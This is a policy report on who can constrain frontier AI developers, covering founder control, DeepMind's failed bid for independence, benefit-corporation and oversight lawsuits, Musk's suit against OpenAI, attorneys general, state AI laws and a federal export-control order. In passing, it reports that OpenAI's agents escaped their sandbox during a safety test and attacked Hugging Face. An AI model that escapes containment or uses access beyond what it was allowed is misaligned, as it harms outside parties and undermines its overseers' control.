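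A month later, The Verge quoted a former employee who called safety "a dead org" at xAI. This is one person's account, and former employees may have grievances. But no known body at xAI or SpaceX could have ordered Musk to keep the safety team or delay Grok 4, and there is no clear case of Musk choosing a costly delay at xAI for safety.

### DeepMind's attempts to become independent

DeepMind's founders sought protection from Google before it bought the London laboratory in January 2014. They secured a promise of an ethics board and, reportedly, a ban on military uses of their technology. Google never published the board's membership. In 2019 The Economist's magazine *1843* described a confidential agreement that would give the ethics board control over any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built.

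Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk describes a 2015 meeting of the ethics board at SpaceX, which Musk hosted and Page attended. Musk came away thinking the board was worthless. No decision by the board has ever become public. If the agreement was as strong as *1843* reported, it might not have applied until DeepMind built AGI, and until then Google could run the laboratory as it liked.

DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had wanted one like a nonprofit's, partly because they thought a single company shouldn't control such powerful AI. Google refused, and DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that the talks were over. Because both sides' preferences are known, the outcome is clear evidence that Google was in charge.

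DeepMind had little bargaining power with Google, which owned all of it, paid for its researchers and computers, and in 2019 wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. DeepMind's researchers could have threatened to leave together, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023, but they are not known to have done so over DeepMind's independence.

DeepMind's founders still had influence after the failure. In 2023 Google combined the laboratory with its other main AI group, Google Brain, and put DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in charge. Hassabis now leads most of Google's advanced AI work, and losing him would hurt the company. He may be better able to delay a model than he would be at a separate laboratory with less money. But his influence depends on his position, and Alphabet can remove him from it.

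Outside reviewers had even less protection. In 2016 DeepMind appointed an independent panel to examine its work with British hospitals. The panel could publish its findings and criticized the company in its reports. Google absorbed the health business after announcing the move in 2018, and the panel ended.

### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outsiders who would discuss subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in AI. The council was due to meet four times that year and could only give advice.

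More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

The council never had the chance to give advice, so its collapse is weak evidence about whether such groups can restrain a company. It does show how much their survival depends on the company. Google could have replaced James, defended her or started again with different members, but it ended the council without consulting its members.

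Google has since relied mostly on internal review. By 2021 its Advanced Technology Review Council, made up largely of Google executives, was reviewing sensitive projects, including DeepMind's. DeepMind has its own safety council and a *Frontier Safety Framework*, which identifies dangerous abilities to test for. These councils can influence a product because they see it before outsiders do and can ask engineers to change it, but their members work for the people whose plans they review.

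In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, to the public several weeks before publishing a safety report. Sixty British politicians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The late report doesn't prove that Google skipped the tests, but outsiders couldn't check them while people were using the model.

Page and Brin together held just under 53% of Alphabet's votes in 2026, and neither had a majority alone. If they disagreed, other shareholders would decide the matter, which could not happen under Zuckerberg or Musk. They have shown no public sign of disagreeing. All ten shareholder proposals failed at the annual meeting in June, including one on the board's oversight of AI, which is listed in Boardroom Alpha's summary of the ballot. A proposal for equal voting rights for all shares received 31% of the votes, or an estimated 96% excluding insiders'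 votes.

Alphabet's chairman is John Hennessy, a computer scientist and former president of Stanford University, so its founders, unlike Zuckerberg and Musk, don't run their company's board meetings. In October 2025 Alphabet created a risk and compliance committee, according to Quartr's *Alphabet (GOOG) Proxy filing summary* (2026). It had agreed to do so when settling a shareholder lawsuit over its antitrust problems. It is not known whether the committee has affected any decision about AI.

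### When controllers chose caution

A controller's freedom from investors can also make caution easier. In January 2018 Zuckerberg said that Facebook had begun showing fewer viral videos for the sake of users' wellbeing, and that this change had cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day. Investors sold shares when he announced further changes to the feed, but they couldn't remove him.

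Those changes had mixed results. In internal documents that The Wall Street Journal published in 2021, employees warned that the new feed rewarded angry posts. Zuckerberg resisted some of their proposed fixes because they might reduce how much users interacted. He was free to reject his staff's advice about whether the changes were working, just as he had been free to accept a loss for a purpose he believed in.

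Two Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, wanted to release an early chatbot to the public. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives refused because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Safety was probably not the only reason, since Google may also have been protecting its search business from an unreliable product. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had given up their executive jobs by then. They could have pushed for a release but apparently did not. Shazeer and De Freitas left in 2021 to start a rival company, and in 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion to license its technology and bring them back.

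After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Page and Brin came back for meetings about Google's response and approved plans for more chatbot features in search, according to The New York Times. Google also planned to speed up fairness reviews and reassess how much risk it would accept. In a 2025 memo to staff working on Gemini, Brin wrote that Google "can't keep building nanny products" and complained about excessive filters.

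Employees have sometimes won concessions too. In 2018, after about 4,000 of them signed a petition, Google decided not to renew a contract to analyze drone footage for the US military, and it promised not to build AI for weapons. Google dropped that promise in February 2025. Hassabis, whose lab had reportedly secured a ban on military uses when Google bought it, co-wrote the post announcing the new principles. The post argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

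## Enforcement by courts, attorneys general and regulators

Google could drop its promise not to build AI for weapons because nobody outside the company had a legal right to enforce it. OpenAI and Anthropic have written more of their promises into charters and agreements that courts can enforce. But courts act only when somebody sues, and those who can sue often have little reason to. Attorneys general have changed more at OpenAI than any shareholder or donor lawsuit has, and in June 2026 the federal government forced a faster change at Anthropic.

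### Who can sue a public benefit corporation

Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* lets only shareholders who together own at least 2% of a PBC sue to make its directors balance profit, the interests of the people it affects and its public purpose. At a listed PBC, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%.

The two thresholds are far apart at a large AI developer. According to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI's business was worth $800 billion, and 2% of that is $16 billion. While OpenAI remains private, only a few large shareholders, such as Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, could sue alone, although smaller ones could sue together. If OpenAI lists its shares, anyone with $2 million of them could sue. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. However, its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single share worth almost nothing, so the trustees seem unable to bring this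 kind of suit and would have to replace directors instead.

A controller who dislikes what the directors are doing can replace them without going to court. An investor who wants high returns usually gains when directors neglect the public purpose, and so would lose money by winning a lawsuit to enforce it. Suppose a shareholder with $2 million of stock in an $800 billion company persuaded a judge to order a safety delay that cost the company $5 billion. The shareholder would lose about $12,500 on the stock but could easily spend millions on lawyers. A charity or a wealthy person worried about AI might think that worth paying, and once the company is publicly listed, they could buy enough shares to sue.

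Plaintiffs would still probably lose. The statute protects directors whose decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director conflicted. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to balance the three interests has not acted disloyally or in bad faith. Delaware companies commonly excuse directors from paying damages for less serious breaches, so directors would rarely have to pay even if a court ordered the company to act differently.

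Directors of an ordinary company may consider other groups only as far as doing so helps shareholders, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026). Public benefit corporation (PBC) status therefore lets directors protect the public but puts little pressure on them to do so. Delaware Lawyer's *Peaceful Coexistence* (2022) explains that a PBC must report to shareholders on its public benefit every two years but does not need outside certification of its performance.

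Delaware created public benefit corporations (PBCs) in 2013, and its courts first ruled on their directors' duties in July 2026. Two lenders had offered a PBC $20 million that it urgently needed, on terms that would raise their stake from around 25% to nearly 85%. A committee of independent directors negotiated the deal, and other shareholders sued. The court dismissed the case in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management L.P.* (Cook, 2026).

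The shareholders' main complaint was that the committee hadn't properly checked whether it could get better terms elsewhere. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge held that PBC directors selling control of a company can't simply seek the best price, as other directors must. The shareholders had challenged only the financial side of a decision that involved all three interests. The judge also read the "sound judgment" test as ruling out only corporate waste, which roughly means giving away the company's assets for nothing. The case was about investors' money, so Delaware's courts have yet to decide what happens when directors give the public purpose too little weight.

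### Directors who miss a danger

Shareholders of any Delaware company can also sue directors for failing to watch for serious risks. Lawyers call these Caremark claims, after a 1996 case. Shareholders must show that the directors acted in bad faith, not just carelessly, either by making no real effort to set up a system for reporting such risks to the board or by knowingly ignoring warnings from the system they had. The judge in the 1996 case called this possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law for a plaintiff to win on.

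In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it, although ice cream was the company's only product. Two years later a judge allowed a similar lawsuit against Boeing's directors over the 737 Max crashes, and their insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it.

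OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety committees, so the argument that worked against Blue Bell would probably fail against them. A shareholder would instead have to prove that the directors received a warning and ignored it. The early signs of the Hugging Face attack did not reach the OpenAI leaders responsible for responding. If nobody told the directors either, they have a good defense. The duty to monitor is therefore weakest when executives fail to pass on bad news, which is one of the main ways oversight of an AI developer can fail.

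Delaware judges have also been reluctant to hold directors liable under this duty for taking bad business risks. They dismissed most of a case against Citigroup's directors over the bank's losses on risky mortgages. Plaintiffs have a better chance if the company broke a law, so new AI safety laws could make these suits easier to win.

SpaceX's shareholders may face a further obstacle because the company is incorporated in Texas. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the stock to sue on the company's behalf. Tesla adopted the 3% threshold the same month the law changed, and 3% of Tesla is worth tens of billions of dollars.

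### Who can enforce a charity's promises

Charities such as the OpenAI Foundation have no shareholders, so the state's attorney general acts for the public. The attorney general can demand records, ask a court to stop the misuse of charitable assets and, in serious cases, seek the removal of directors.

Until 1964, only the attorney general could sue in California to enforce a charitable trust, which is a legal obligation to use property for a particular charitable purpose. That year the state's supreme court extended the right to people with a special interest in the trust, such as its trustees, reasoning that attorneys general could not watch every charity. Later courts let some donors sue too, according to the January 2026 order in *Musk v. Altman* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Members of the public still cannot sue, even though OpenAI's stated mission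 is to benefit all of them.

Attorneys general have the most leverage when a charity needs their approval. OpenAI dropped its December 2024 plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Because OpenAI had made the plan public, the reversal is strong evidence that the attorneys general changed its decision, although Musk's lawsuit and public criticism may have contributed.

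### Musk's case against OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and donated about $38 million to it between 2016 and 2020. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in federal court. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust that required OpenAI to remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly. He accused the defendants of breaching this trust, enriching themselves and committing fraud, and accused Microsoft of helping them.

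Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring in March 2025 but offered a quick trial. Fortune (2025) reported that the case would depend on whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, and that the judge seemed inclined to stop the conversion if they had.

In January 2026 the judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to end the case before trial. OpenAI argued that Musk had no right to sue, partly because he had given much of the money through intermediaries. The judge ruled that he could sue as a donor, and that a jury should decide whether he had attached conditions to his gifts. The evidence included private notes from November 2017 in which Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". The judge thought one could read the notes as showing that Brockman intended to deceive Musk.

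On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, so it never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). Only the charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims remained. Musk had three years to bring the charitable trust claim, so he was too late if he knew, or should have known, of the grounds for it before August 2021.

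OpenAI pointed out that it created its for-profit arm in 2019 and that Altman sent Musk the proposed terms in 2018. Musk replied that he did not understand the extent of the change until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jurors never had to consider OpenAI's argument that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival company.

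The American Bazaar reported that Musk dismissed the outcome as "a calendar technicality". OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called it substantive because, in his view, Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor. Musk says he will appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and the question of when Musk learned what OpenAI was doing is mostly factual.

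Musk asked for Altman's removal from OpenAI's board and for any damages to go to OpenAI's charity, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). His expert traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations. Musk won neither remedy, and OpenAI had completed its restructuring seven months before the verdict. Few other donors could have paid for such a case, and Musk's ownership of a competing AI company made it easy for OpenAI to question his motives.

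The lawsuit made a lot of evidence public, including Satya Nadella's messages about OpenAI's new directors and Zico Kolter's testimony about the safety committee. Critics and attorneys general can use this material, but its release did not require OpenAI to do anything.

### Supervising OpenAI after the restructuring

The October 2025 agreements gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware a continuing role in overseeing OpenAI. If OpenAI broke the conditions, either could go to court without showing a financial loss or owning shares. But they can no longer delay the restructuring, so to enforce a condition they would have to investigate and perhaps sue one of the world's most valuable companies.

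Most of the visible activity has been in California. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Reuters in February that his office was building an AI accountability program (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). In January, the office ordered xAI to stop generating sexual images of people without their consent.

In September, Bonta opened an investigation into the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, quotes him saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". The restructuring agreement gives him a reason to ask what the safety committee knew and did, which outsiders have been unable to find out. He had announced no findings by late October, when critics published their *OpenAI Report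 Card*. The same critics had complained to him in May about the overlapping boards, but they seem to have no right to enforce the agreement themselves.

OpenAI met one condition by appointing Paul Christiano only to the Foundation's board, and this is the clearest visible effect of any of the conditions. Such conditions are easy to enforce because anyone can count directors. It is much harder to check whether directors ignored investors' interests when they discussed safety.

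Officials with no part in the agreements have also put pressure on OpenAI. The Iowa Attorney General announced on 3 August 2026 that 15 states wanted the company to explain the Hugging Face attack (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Three weeks later Alabama issued a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). In October the FTC demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic hand over documents about safety incidents, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. Ten attorneys general also asked the SEC to examine Altman's business dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

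These officials can make a company hand over documents that its directors may never have asked for. Their powers mostly come from consumer protection and similar laws, so they can act without deciding whether OpenAI has kept to its mission. But an investigation begins after something has gone wrong, and attorneys general have many other cases. In California and Delaware they are elected, and a successor might care less about AI or more about keeping the company in the state.

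### A lawsuit to stop the most advanced models

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

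This avoids the limits on who can enforce a charity's or a PBC's duties, but California's unfair competition law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled, in a case that a medical association brought against the insurer Aetna, that an organization could meet this test by spending its own resources to counter the practice. The nonprofits may be able to meet it if they spent money responding to AI risks.

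It would be harder to persuade a judge to halt much of an industry because of harm that has not happened yet. The leaders' warnings show that they took the danger seriously, but not that continuing is unfair under the law, particularly if the companies argue that careless rivals would otherwise take the lead. If the nonprofits did win, the order would bind Musk and Zuckerberg as firmly as Anthropic's founders, regardless of who holds the votes.

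### What the state laws add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks, and to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so roughly eight minutes of revenue would cover the maximum fine for one violation.

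SB 53 may still matter because it turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. xAI missed its own deadline for a safety framework in 2025 and faced only criticism. Under the law, a company that breaks its framework can face a public case, and its shareholders would have a stronger argument that the directors had tolerated lawbreaking. But the company writes the framework, so it can reduce its legal risk by promising less. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers. The law did not prevent this retreat, though the finding does not show that the law caused it.

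SB 53 also protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities or within the company. Large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns and must generally pass those concerns to officers and directors every quarter. This could help warnings like those before the Hugging Face attack reach the board, and would make it harder for directors to claim later that they hadn't been told.

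California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, but does not require them to tell the public. KQED reports that the Hugging Face attack did not count because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. If Hugging Face had kept quiet about the attack, SB 53 would not have forced OpenAI to disclose it. OpenAI later urged California's governor to strengthen the law by requiring independent audits and shutdown controls.

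New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, and the state announced a maximum of $3 million for later ones. The 72-hour deadline would help only if the incident qualifies as critical and the company has noticed it.

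Illinois's SB 315 imposes similar duties and also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Research on corporate monitors suggests that the audits could be the most useful addition, since Gallo and colleagues found fewer violations while a monitor was at the company. But those monitors worked on site for years with prosecutors' backing, so an auditor who visits once a year and hopes to be rehired by the company may find less.

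SB 53 mainly requires developers to tell outsiders more, and those outsiders decide how to respond. It doesn't change who owns a developer or elects its directors, and it gives no official the power to stop a release. The FTC's proposal for Meta went further on this last point, because it would have held back new products until an assessor approved the company's privacy program.

### The order that withdrew two models

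The federal government showed much greater power on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls, the laws on sending technology to foreign countries or people, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

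Anthropic had already shown what it wanted to do by releasing the models. By the standard used for boards and committees, this is about as clear a case of constraint as there can be. Neither the founders' votes, the Trust nor the large investors could prevent it. A company also can't treat the penalty as a business expense, because deliberately breaking export-control law can bring up to 20 years in prison.

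| Action | Timing | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's board dismissed Altman | 17 to 21 November 2023 | He returned and most of the directors left |
| Attorneys general reviewed OpenAI's restructuring | About ten months from plan to agreement | The nonprofit kept control |
| Musk sued OpenAI | 21 months from filing to verdict | The court ordered no change |
| OpenAI's safety committee requested two delays | Lengths not public | Management waited |
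| Commerce Department acted against Anthropic | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | Anthropic withdrew two models for 19 days |

The government can sometimes restrict a model without issuing an order, as when OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that June had called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis argues that the government has created a licensing system in practice. Companies may not feel free to refuse a request after seeing a competitor lose two products for 19 days.

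A safety committee has some advantages over a government department. It can examine a model during training, ask for one more test and settle for a short delay. Officials outside the company may learn about a danger only when the model is nearly ready or already on sale. A company that goes two weeks without its best models can also lose customers who did nothing dangerous with them. But a committee's order works only if management obeys it or someone can replace the management, whereas the Commerce Department did not need anyone at Anthropic to agree.

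The same independence makes the power easier to abuse. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the statute that courts normally use to strike down arbitrary acts by federal agencies. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, but that is harder to prove than that the agency gave a bad reason or none at all. In early November 2026 the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without published criteria, competitors don't know whether officials would treat them the same way, nor can the public judge whether a withdrawal made anyone safer.

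Anthropic was already in a political dispute with the administration before the June order. Early in 2026, the Defense Department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge in California sided with Anthropic in an early ruling. The dispute shows that officials may use their power to remove a company's safety limits as well as to impose them. The June order was not necessarily retaliation, since a powerful model can raise real security concerns whoever makes it.

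Attorneys general can have political motives too, but they usually have to persuade a judge before they can force a company to change its products. Republican attorneys general in Iowa and Alabama and a Democratic one in California have investigated OpenAI, so it is harder to dismiss all the investigations as partisan. Requiring the federal government to give reasons, set an end date and defend its orders in court would add similar protection. These requirements would also slow the government down, and a dangerous model might already be in use by the time a judge ruled.
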